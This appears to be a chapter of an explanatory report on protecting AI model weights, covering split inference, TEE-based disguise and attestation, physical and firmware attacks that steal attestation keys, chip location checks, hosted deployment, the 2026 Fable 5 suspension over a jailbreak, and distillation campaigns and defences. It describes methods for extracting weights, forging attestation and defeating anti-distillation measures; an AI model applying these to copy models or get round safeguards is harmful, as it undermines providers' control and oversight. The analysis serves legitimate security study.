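The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as hours wrap around on a clock. In a small example, numbers wrap at 101 and a layer has a single weight of 5, split into 3 on the device and 2 on the server. For an input of 5 and a mask of 40, the server sends the device 45. The device returns 3 × 45 = 135, which wraps to 34. The server had stored 3 × 40 = 120, which wraps to 19. It subtracts this from the device's result to get 34 − 19 = 15, then adds its own 2 × 5 = 10 to get 25, the correct answer.

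The device saw only the number 45. The mask was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so 45 was equally likely for every possible input and reveals nothing about the actual input. The masks cancel exactly, so they don't reduce the model's accuracy.

Each mask is safe to use only once. If the server used the same mask for two inputs, the device's owner could subtract one message from the other and learn the difference between the inputs.

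### What SLIP-SEC proves

Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) give the security proofs in more detail in *SLIP-SEC*. They first consider a device that follows the protocol but records everything, and prove that its owner learns nothing from the exchange beyond the model's input, its output and the weights already on the device. This holds however much computing power the owner has, because the masked messages are random numbers.

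They then consider a device that returns false results. To catch it, the server picks a secret list of random numbers, z, and calculates zW_D in advance. When the device returns a result y for a masked input x, the server checks that

z · y = (zW_D) · x

The check takes 8,192 multiplications for the example matrix, instead of nearly 17 million. With numbers that wrap at a prime p, a false result passes the check with probability 1/p. Over L layers, with m secret lists for each, the chance that the server accepts a wrong final answer is at most L/pᵐ. If p is about 2.1 billion and the model has 70 layers, this upper limit is one in 31 million with one list per layer and one in 66 quadrillion with two.

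These proofs cover only the messages between the device and the server. Jain and colleagues assume that the provider has found a safe way to split the weights. If the weights on the device are enough to rebuild the model, an attacker can ignore the protocol.

Jain and colleagues also assume a perfect channel that always delivers messages and never alters them. Real networks drop connections, and if a server retried an interrupted request with a new input and the old mask, it would break the rule against reusing masks. They leave such network problems, weak random numbers and side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use) to whoever deploys the system.

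The 2025 proof also describes a simpler network than the 2024 design, one in which the provider splits every layer. The 2024 design splits only some layers. The device calculates the unmasked input to each run of split layers, and the server sends it an unmasked result whenever the next layer is not split. The device's owner can therefore study each run separately, which a customer of a hosted model can't do. If a run is a single layer, the owner can again solve equations for its weights.

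### The price of fresh masks

To prepare a mask, the server must calculate W_D r, which is as much work as the device will later do with it. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation. The server can prepare masks at quiet times, but for every split layer it does slightly more work than if it ran the layer itself.

The headline figure is that the server does 1.5% as many operations as the full model needs. It comes from a simplified version of Llama 2, Meta's language model, in which all 224 matrices are the same size and 70 are split. Generating fresh masks would add another 31% (70/224) of the full model's operations. The 1.5% appears to assume that the server instead builds each mask by combining 50 stored noise vectors.

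Shortcuts of this kind can defeat the masking. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) studied systems that build every mask from the same small set of precomputed noise vectors. The masks look random, but they all lie in the same small space. An attacker who collects enough of them can work out that space and use it to remove the masks from later messages.

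In one test, Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets protecting a layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in about six minutes. Fresh masks would have prevented this but made the system 37 to 55 times slower. The trusted part of that system did its arithmetic on an ordinary processor, so the slowdown should be smaller on a cloud server with graphics chips.

Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the designs that use masks, but they did not attack it. Their attack relied on choosing some of the values the system masked, which may be harder in SLIP. Even so, the security proofs require masks drawn at random from every possible value, and masks made from 50 ingredients don't meet that condition, so a provider apparently can't have both the proof and the 1.5%.

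### How well the device's part works alone

Refael and colleagues tested their splits on three language models, LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Lower is better. The complete models scored around 10.

In each model, at least a few types of layer were very fragile. Removing fewer than ten components from the matrix of one such layer, in only one of the model's blocks (groups of layers), could push perplexity into the thousands. These figures are averages over all the blocks, so a few very sensitive blocks may account for much of the damage. In tests that skipped whole blocks, skipping early ones did the most harm.

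It is easier to break a model than to prevent its repair, so the researchers also tested whether fine-tuning could restore a damaged one. They removed components from blocks at the beginning and end of Phi-2, then fine-tuned the rest for ten passes through Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Before fine-tuning, all the damaged versions performed at chance level. Repair became easier as the device held more of the model, but versions in which the server kept between 2.5% and 8% of the weights "remained robust" against repair.

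This is encouraging but limited evidence for safety, because it covers one fairly small model, one dataset and one method of fine-tuning. The definition of safety covers every efficient attacker, but the experiment didn't test one who can query the complete model while repairing the damaged one, or one who uses the geometry of the missing components to reduce the number of unknowns.

### The cost of distance

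A split model has to contact the server repeatedly to produce a single answer. Refael and colleagues estimated the delay for their simplified Llama 2, rather than timing a working system. They assumed that it processed 32 pieces of text together over a connection with a 35-millisecond delay. Their estimate was 222 milliseconds in total, with 150 for the device's calculations, 71 for the network and less than 1 for the server's calculations.

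The network figure is far too low. It includes the 35-millisecond delay only once, but 70 split layers in sequence need 70 exchanges, which take at least 2.45 seconds. The paper also lists 1.848 million numbers to transfer, while its own formula gives

4,096 × 32 × 141 = 18.48 million

These take another 3 seconds at four bytes each and 25 megabytes a second. The total should be about 5.6 seconds on the paper's own assumptions.

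Delay matters most when a model is writing. Language models produce text one token at a time, a token here being a word or part of a word and nothing to do with a licence token. Each new token needs another pass through all the layers, so

tokens per second ≤ 1 / (exchanges per token × time per exchange)

If each token requires five exchanges between the device and the server, and each exchange takes 20 milliseconds, the network alone adds 100 milliseconds per token. The model then can't produce more than 10 tokens a second, however fast the device is.

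| Exchanges per token | 1 ms each | 20 ms each | 35 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 tokens a second | 10 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 25 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 70 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The middle row is a fairer estimate for SLIP's example, which splits ten blocks of seven matrices. Some matrices in a block share an input, so the server can send that input once and needs only four exchanges per block. Even then, a user with a 35-millisecond round trip to the server would wait 1.4 seconds for each token.

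Refael and colleagues suggest splitting very few layers where users need quick replies, and see more promise in using the method for work that can wait, such as summarising or indexing documents. But splitting fewer layers leaves an attacker with less to rebuild. The other way to reduce delay is to move the trusted part closer to the device. A server in the customer's own building might answer in a millisecond, but the provider would then have to protect it there.

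### Shipping all the weights in disguise

Several research groups have put the trusted part inside the device, in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-isolated part of a processor meant to hide its contents from the machine's owner. TEEs are usually too slow to run a large model, so the device's graphics chip does the heavy multiplication using disguised weights, and the TEE corrects the results. The provider ships every weight, but keeps the information needed to undo the disguise in the TEE.

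Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined seven of these schemes in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* and showed that each disguises weights with one or more of the same four operations.

| Operation | Schemes that use it | What the disguised matrix still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Change a small number of weights | NNSplitter, Magnitude | Nearly all the weights |
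| Add a matrix made of a few components | LoRO, ArrowCloak | Each column, apart from its part in a few directions |
| Shuffle the columns | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak | Every column, in the wrong order |
| Rescale the columns | Soter, TSQP, ArrowCloak | The proportions within each column |

These leftovers are useful to an attacker because companies often make their private models by fine-tuning public ones, and the columns of the private model still resemble those of the public model. An attacker who has the public model can match the columns, undo much of the disguise and repair the rest with a little fine-tuning.

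Zhou and colleagues built an attack based on this principle and tested it on four models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They report that it extracted high-fidelity copies from the earlier schemes, using labelled examples equal to no more than 1% of the original training set. They count an attack as successful if the copy's accuracy is within five percentage points of the original's.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes the rows and columns together. On average, it reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copies to what an attacker could achieve just by querying the model. But they tested it only against their existing attack, which they did not adapt to the new disguise, and they do not claim that it is secure in general.

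SLIP is not among the seven schemes, but it resembles LoRO in that it subtracts a matrix made of a few components from the original, where LoRO adds one. If a provider used SLIP to protect a fine-tuned version of a public model, an attacker could try to replace the missing components with the public model's strongest ones. Refael and colleagues did not test this. A provider that trained its model from scratch and never published a version of it would be less exposed, because the attacker would have no public parent model to use.

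### How much control the provider gains

Hybrid inference is most effective as a way to withdraw access. The server does part of the computation for every answer, so the provider can cut a customer off even partway through one. The customer has no stored permission or key that would keep working afterward, and replaying the server's old responses doesn't help because they depend on the input.

At most, the protocol aims to stop a customer from learning more about the model than they would by querying a hosted one. The customer could still copy the model by distillation. Refael and colleagues say that their protocol does not prevent this, and that the known defences, such as limiting the number of queries, are ad hoc. If the split turned out to be unsafe, it would also give an attacker a head start on copying the model.

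The provider's control over modification depends on how much of the model it splits. The check in SLIP-SEC is meant to catch wrong answers, but it should also catch a customer who fine-tunes the weights on the device, because the results would no longer match the server's records. This works only for the layers the server checks. In a version that splits ten of 32 blocks, the customer can change the other 22, and the server has no direct way to detect it. Refael and colleagues tested fine-tuning as a way to repair a model, not to remove its refusals, so their results don't show how easily someone could remove them.

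SLIP does not itself limit how the model is used, but its definition gives the input to both the device and the server, so the provider could read each request and refuse to help with harmful ones. This works only if the server starts the calculation from the request it has read. If the first layers run only on the device, a customer could show the server a harmless request and process a different one.

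Customers also lose privacy when the provider screens their requests, as they would with OML. Keeping the text on the device and sending the server only the numbers that the model's first layers produce does not reliably protect their privacy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a survey of language models on local devices, warn that attackers can use these numbers to reconstruct the input.

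*LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) measured how much text leaks this way. The researchers split GPT-2 after its sixth layer and gave an attacker the numbers crossing the split, together with the public version of the first six layers. The attacker recovered 94.2% of the tokens, but only 13.7% of the 32-token passages without error. A few wrong words would do little to protect a medical letter or a contract. Hybrid inference therefore keeps such documents little more private from the provider than a hosted model does, even though most of the computing happens on the customer's machine.

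## Hardware attestation before a server grants access

A server that sends out a decryption key normally can't tell what will happen to it. The program asking for the key may be the provider's own, or a copy that the machine's owner has changed to save the key to a file. Remote attestation is a protocol in which a machine gives a distant server evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. A provider can require this evidence before sending the key, and then send it only into a TEE, the isolated part of a processor.

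### From measurement to key release

A typical exchange has six steps:

1. The customer's machine loads the provider's program into a TEE. The processor calculates a measurement of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
2. The program creates a pair of keys inside the TEE and keeps the private one there.
3. The server sends a nonce.
4. The processor writes a report containing the measurement, the nonce, the program's public key and the version of the processor's firmware. It signs the report with its attestation key.
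5. The server verifies the signature and compares the report with its policy, which lists the programs it accepts and the oldest firmware it allows.
6. If everything matches, the server encrypts the model's key with the public key from the report. Only the program inside the TEE can decrypt it.

The server can rely on the signature because the processor's manufacturer certifies the attestation key, so anyone can trace a report back to a genuine chip (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The signed report must contain the program's public key, or the owner could substitute his own and read the server's reply.

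Attestation, unlike a licence check, lets the server decide whether to grant access. If the owner alters the program, its measurement changes too, and the server sends nothing.

The firmware version matters because an attacker may know a flaw in an old version and reinstall it. AMD's server processors have an elegant protection against this, which Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe. Each chip contains a secret root seed. In simplified form, the chip starts from that seed, s₂₅₅, and repeatedly applies a one-way function H:

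s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), and so on down to s₀

Firmware version 20 receives a signing key derived from s₂₀. An attacker who breaks version 20 can calculate s₁₉ and all earlier values, but can't reverse H to get s₂₁. The attacker therefore can't forge a signed report that the chip runs version 21, and a server that requires version 21 will deny access.

The attestation report covers only the software that the TEE loaded at launch. If someone later uses a bug in the provider's program to take control of it, the measurement will still be correct.

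### Attestation without special hardware

Cheap devices often have no TEE, so researchers have tried to attest them with software alone. *Code Attestation with Compressed Instruction Code* (Vetter and Westhoff, 2011) describes the usual approach for small sensors. The server sends a nonce, and the device uses it to calculate a checksum over everything in its program memory. If someone has changed the program, the checksum should be wrong.

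A dishonest device can keep a copy of the original program and calculate the right answer from that. To prevent this, designers set a strict time limit, because fetching the original from slower memory takes longer, and filled unused memory with random numbers to leave no room for extra code. Vetter and Westhoff report that Castelluccia and colleagues got around both defenses. Ordinary programs can be compressed, by 12% to 47% in the cases they cite, so an attacker could still find space despite the random filling.

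As a remedy, Vetter and Westhoff propose storing the program in compressed form, which requires a modified microcontroller. They concede that this makes sense only if it costs less than a tamper-resistant chip.

Timing is also a poor way to check a machine whose speed the server doesn't know. One way of cheating the scheme would add an estimated delay of up to 40 seconds on a device that reads one megabyte of memory a second, but less than one second on one that reads 50 megabytes a second. A PC's owner can buy a faster machine, and a server checking it over the internet must also allow for network delays.

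### MLCapsule

*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) presents an early design for running a provider's model inside a customer's TEE. It uses SGX, Intel's technology for isolating part of a program in an "enclave". The customer downloads the enclave's code and starts it, and the processor attests to it. The provider then sends the weights, encrypted so that only that enclave can read them. The enclave stores them on the customer's disk, encrypted with a key that the processor can recreate only for the same enclave on the same machine.

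MLCapsule needs a connection only for this setup. The user's data stays on their machine, and they can read the enclave's code beforehand to check that it sends nothing out.

Hanzlik and colleagues wanted the local copy to reveal no more than a hosted model would, and they gave this an exact meaning. An attacker A gets either the real system or a fake one. The fake contains an encrypted string of zeros in place of the weights, and takes its answers from a hosted copy of the model. The design is secure if, for every efficient attacker, the difference

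|Pr[A(real) = 1] − Pr[A(fake) = 1]|

is negligibly small. Someone who can't tell the two apart gains nothing from having the encrypted weights, since the fake doesn't contain any. They proved that MLCapsule meets this standard on two conditions: the encryption must be sound, and nobody must be able to forge an attestation report. The second condition depends on the hardware and can't be proved on paper. Hanzlik and colleagues themselves warned that nobody should use the SGX processors of the time, because other researchers had just broken them.

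The enclave can also enforce a limit on queries, set by the provider, and return an error once the user reaches it. But the count is stored in a file on the user's disk, and SGX can't check whether that file is the latest version, so a user could restore an older one with a lower count. For the same reason, Petrie's chip licences need memory that the owner can't rewrite. Hanzlik and colleagues suggest hardware counters as a solution. They also suggest a stricter option, similar to OML, where the provider signs a short code for each input, though the user then has to be online for every query.

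An enclave could also check each request against the provider's rules before answering, on the user's machine and without showing the request to anyone. In OML and hybrid inference, by contrast, a provider has to read requests to refuse harmful ones. Hanzlik and colleagues used an enclave's checks to defend against people who try to copy a model through its answers, and found that the overhead was negligible. However, the provider can't update the rules on a machine that never reconnects.

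Speed and memory were the main practical limits. One image classifier, VGG-16, took 1.55 times as long inside the enclave, and a smaller one, MobileNet, took 2.16 times as long. Language models would have slowed down much more, because they consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. One layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix took 97 milliseconds inside the enclave and 4.6 outside it, and that matrix alone would fill most of the 90 megabytes an enclave could use.

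Phones still face this trade-off. According to Huang and colleagues' survey of AI in mobile apps, a phone can run a whole model inside a TEE, or protect only selected layers or weights and run the rest normally. The second option is faster, but the phone's owner can study whatever is left outside the TEE.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Newer server processors can protect an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) instead of a small enclave. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The general approach is called confidential computing. It was of limited use for large models until Nvidia extended it to the graphics chips that do most of the models' computation.

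*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The hardware protects the weights, the user's prompts and the generated text in the processor, in the graphics chip's memory and on the links between them. A remote party checks reports from both the Intel processor and the Nvidia chip, and the graphics chip releases the session keys only after the checks succeed. Much of the slowdown seen with MLCapsule has gone. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) summarises tests on the previous generation, Hopper, as showing that heavy computation ran at close to normal speed, while work that moves a lot of data between chips slowed down.

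Hardware attestation has gaps. According to *The Serialized Bridge*, a customer renting part of a multi-chip Blackwell server can verify the processor, the graphics chips' protected mode and the general health of the network between them, but can't yet verify the software that manages that network or the routes it has set up. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, says that Nvidia's H100 relies on a trusted Intel or AMD processor to attest to the rest of the system. A flaw in that processor can therefore expose a model even if the graphics chip it runs on is sound.

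Attestation has to succeed before the protected work begins, but it doesn't require any contact with the server afterwards. The provider's remaining control depends on what the program does with the key. If the TEE stores the key permanently, as in MLCapsule, the customer can stay offline forever and the provider can't revoke access. If the TEE holds the key only in memory, the machine has to request it again after every restart, and the provider can then refuse. To cut off a machine that never restarts, the provider would also need to build an expiry date into the program and check it against a clock that the owner can't change.

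Google announced in 2025 that customers could run its Gemini models on their own premises through Google Distributed Cloud, using Nvidia's confidential computing. It also offers the models for "air-gapped" sites, which have no connection to Google or the internet, so Google can't cut off such a site by refusing its requests. Anthropic's published 2025 work on confidential inference was early research into protecting users' data and model weights during processing, so it doesn't establish how often a customer's machine would have to check in.

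### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat these protections with a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to the newer type of memory in current servers. The prices below come from KU Leuven's announcement, *TEE.fail* and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), which gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the Battering RAM and WireTap devices.

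| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | The server's memory | Up to $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel's SGX |
| TEE.fail | The server's memory and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

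Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes.

The stolen attestation keys do more damage than the stolen data. An attacker can use one to sign a false report that a program in ordinary memory is running in a genuine, updated TEE. The signature is valid, so a server cannot detect the false report by checking it. Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer as their own, and then ran AI software with no protection. A provider's server that received this report would have sent the attacker the model's key.

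The underlying weakness is that server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address into the same form every time, which reveals patterns. Intel's older SGX for PCs did not do this, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Changing the encryption method let servers protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that an update can't fix the weakness on existing processors. Sakurai thinks waiting for better hardware is unrealistic as of 2026.

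Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were out of scope and that it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An optional integrity check on its newer Xeon processors does give some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel did not change its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. It does, however, offer firmware updates in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* for another attack that requires physical access, even though it considers that attack out of scope too.

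### Attacks through software in 2026

Two further attacks on AMD processors, both public by May 2026, need no access to the hardware. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that researchers at ETH Zurich had found a flaw they named Fabricked, which lets a dishonest host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack worked every time they tried it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware fixes for what appears to be the same flaw and gives the version numbers an updated machine should report. A server can protect itself by refusing any machine that reports a lower number.

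That remedy fails if an attacker can forge the version number, as Shen and Qin did on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They extracted the root seed (s₂₅₅ in the simplified chain above), and anyone who has it can calculate the signing key for every firmware version, including those AMD has yet to release. They told AMD about the first part of the attack in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD acknowledged the first part and published a notice about it in May.

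The seed is part of the chip, so a firmware update shouldn't make a leaked seed secret again. A cautious provider could refuse to send keys to any Milan processor, but that would shut out honest customers who own them, and the provider would have to do the same to another generation whenever someone broke it.

### Why an owner is harder to stop than an employee

Chip companies designed confidential computing mainly for people who rent computers in somebody else's data centre and worry that the cloud company's software, or an administrator with a password, might read their data. The chip companies leave physical security to the cloud company, which has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. An employee who wants to attack a server has to reach the right machine, open it and fit a device without a colleague noticing. Researchers at KU Leuven suggest that maintenance staff or a government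 could do this, and say that their own attack leaves no trace.

When a provider ships a model to a customer's premises, the roles are reversed, and the party the provider distrusts controls the hardware. The customer can spend a year working on an opened machine, hire specialists, and replace any server they ruin. The TEE.fail attack requires control of the operating system, which would be hard for a technician to get but which the customer has from the start. The customer also chooses which processor to buy, so they can look for a generation that someone has already broken.

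Some blockchain networks already rely on TEEs in machines that strangers control. Chuang and colleagues examined one of them, Secret, which has a market value of $57 million. Secret keeps transactions private with one master key, which every participating machine holds inside an enclave. The researchers extracted a private key from one machine's enclave, which was enough to obtain the master key and end privacy across the whole network.

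A model's weights are also one secret shared among many machines. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of extracting them, independently of the others. With ten customers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 500 customers it is over 99%.

The most promising response to the physical attacks is to check who looks after a machine as well as what it is running. In Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, an organisation records the unique ID of each of its processors and signs a certificate for each one. After the normal attestation, a server checks that the ID in the attestation report matches one of these certificates. An attacker who has stolen the attestation key from his own machine still fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to his chip's ID, which the organisation hasn't certified. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.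 Intel has proposed something similar for its own processors, and AMD offers a version for cloud companies.

This works well if the provider trusts the organisation. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, but a customer running a model on its own premises always can. In that case, the certificate proves only that the server is on the customer's premises. It may still help with accountability, because a provider could send keys only to named machines at a hospital it has vetted, and would know whom to question if the model leaked.

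### Checking where a chip is

A server's operator might also want to know which country a machine is in, especially if it contains AI chips whose export the United States restricts. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location checks would let honest owners show cheaply that they still have their chips, and would let an authority deactivate chips that turn up in a prohibited country. If regulators trusted the checks enough, they might not need to extend export controls to the countries through which smugglers send chips, though O'Gara and colleagues think the required confidence might be extremely high.

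One way to check location is to time a reply. The server sends a nonce, the chip signs it with a key that should never leave the chip, and the server measures the round trip, t. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip's distance is at most

d = 200,000 × t / 2

If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds over optical fibre, it is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal arrive sooner. A radio link could raise the limit to about 1,500 kilometres, because radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass.

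A chip that replied to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could not be in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A server in Hanoi would be less useful, because the Chinese border is under 200 kilometres away and even a 2-millisecond reply could come from the other side. A slow reply proves little, since the chip may have been smuggled or the network may be congested. Regulators would need many servers close to where chips are supposed to be, and a way to deal with honest owners who have poor connections.

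The test also locates only the key that signs the reply. An owner who extracted the key could leave it on a cheap computer in Singapore and use the chip anywhere. TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel processors, not AI chips, but it gives reason to doubt that a key will stay in a chip whose owner has plenty of time and wants to remove it.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced AI chips before companies could export them. Nvidia publicly opposed building "kill switches" and back doors into chips that summer, arguing that hostile hackers would exploit them. This objection has more force against remote deactivation than against a location check, which can report where a chip is and leave it running. A location check would still reveal to someone where a company keeps its computers, and a badly designed one could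 introduce a security flaw.

### The purpose of the work

A server can use attestation to verify that a customer is running the provider's unaltered model, with its safety filter in place, on a suitable processor, but attestation doesn't reveal what the customer is using the model for. A fraudster and a charity writing fundraising letters would send identical reports. The customer can also collect the model's answers and use them for distillation, unless the attested program limits how many it gives.

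A provider can put rules about use into the program, as MLCapsule allows, and attestation gives good evidence that those rules were there when the program started. The program still has to recognise a harmful request from its text. A provider that hosts the model itself can also review suspicious conversations and notice when several accounts are working on the same scheme. A provider whose model runs in a customer's TEE can't do either if the program keeps everything local, and hospitals and banks often run the model on their own premises for exactly that privacy.

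## Models run entirely on the provider's servers

A provider can stop customers from extracting a model's weights from their own machines by never sending the weights there, as in hosted deployment.

### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted model to find the error in a piece of code. Providers differ in the details, but a request typically goes through six steps:

1. The server identifies the account from a login or secret key. It checks that the account is in good standing, has permission to use this model and is within its limits.
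2. A classifier, which is a smaller AI system trained to recognise dangerous requests, reads the text. If it finds a problem, the server refuses the request or passes it to a less capable model.
3. The server adds the provider's own instructions and runs the model.
4. A classifier checks the answer.
5. The server logs the account, the time, the request and the answer, so the provider can look for patterns of misuse later.
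6. The server sends the answer to the programmer.

A user can alter the program on their own machine, but this changes only what it sends to the server. In a licence check, the server decides whether the licence is valid, and the user's machine acts on that decision. With a hosted model, the server enforces its own decision, so a refused request never reaches the model. To replace the provider's server, an emulator would need an equally good model.

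Running a model only on the provider's servers makes several controls much harder to avoid. Shevlane mentions quotas on each user's requests. A user of MLCapsule could reset such a count by restoring an old file, but a provider that hosts the model keeps the count in its own records. The provider can also check what other companies build on its model. If a company promises a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions, the provider can see the instructions the company sends and notice if they start to allow other subjects.

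The provider can also set different rules for different customers. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

Changes to a hosted model take effect for everyone at once. Anthropic used to let customers write the opening words of Claude's reply, which can steer the rest of it. It removed this feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Customers could not keep the feature by declining an update, whereas players of *NBA 2K25* could in principle keep an older copy of the game.

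### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 also shows how quickly a provider can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a US government order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Department of Commerce issued the order using export control powers.

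A provider can use its servers to enforce a rule about users only if it has the relevant facts about them. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the finding was narrow and did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. The company later said that several less capable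 models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

Most of this information comes from Anthropic, which opposed the order. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the government had stronger evidence.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 slightly earlier, after the government approved it on 26 June. Customers could use Anthropic's other models throughout, but for 19 days nobody outside the company could use Fable 5. It returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming.

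If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people who already had copies could have kept using them throughout, without the new classifier.

### Copying a model through its answers

Hosting a model doesn't prevent distillation, because the provider has to send out the answers that someone copying the model needs. Distillation is a normal way for AI companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

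In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's outputs, which they collected in over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replacements for politically sensitive answers |
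| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, programming, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it says the companies got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

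These figures show why a limit on each account does little to stop a well-organised copier. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Even if those had all taken place in a single month, that would be about 22 a day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed.

The individual requests could also look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The request became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts.

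Anthropic says it identified the companies through IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It found MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic competes with them and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. Outsiders can't confirm from what Anthropic published that the three companies were responsible. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a copier's model improved.

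There have been other, similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect answers. Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that involved 100,000 queries. In April, the White House accused mostly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

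On 8 September, three US security agencies named the three companies that Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, not just a supplement to it. The agencies' support makes the basic accusation more credible, though they presumably relied partly on evidence from the American companies.

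### When does a defence against distillation count as broken?

Some researchers have tried to make a model's answers less useful for training a copy. In antidistillation sampling, the server slightly changes how the model chooses its words, favouring those that should make a copy worse. In the method's original tests, this reduced the accuracy of the copier's model by about 40% and that of the provider's own model by about 20%.

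Libon and colleagues argue that such figures mean little without a description of the attacker. They want researchers to specify how many requests the attacker can make, how many different questions the attacker has, and what the provider's service lets customers send and see. The original tests assumed an attacker who asked each question once and trained on the answers exactly as they arrived.

They repeated the experiment with the same 5,231 school mathematics questions and models, but slightly more capable attackers. Just deleting repetitive passages from the answers recovered much of the lost accuracy. An attacker who could make twice as many requests as there were questions recovered nearly all of it at the three mildest settings of the defence. Letting the attacker choose the first word of each answer added about five percentage points more. With enough requests, this almost completely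 defeated the defence at every setting that left the provider's model at least 70% accurate.

A provider can't easily fix this with a stricter quota. If the defence spoils some answers, honest customers will also ask again, and a quota that allows their retries will also allow the copier's.

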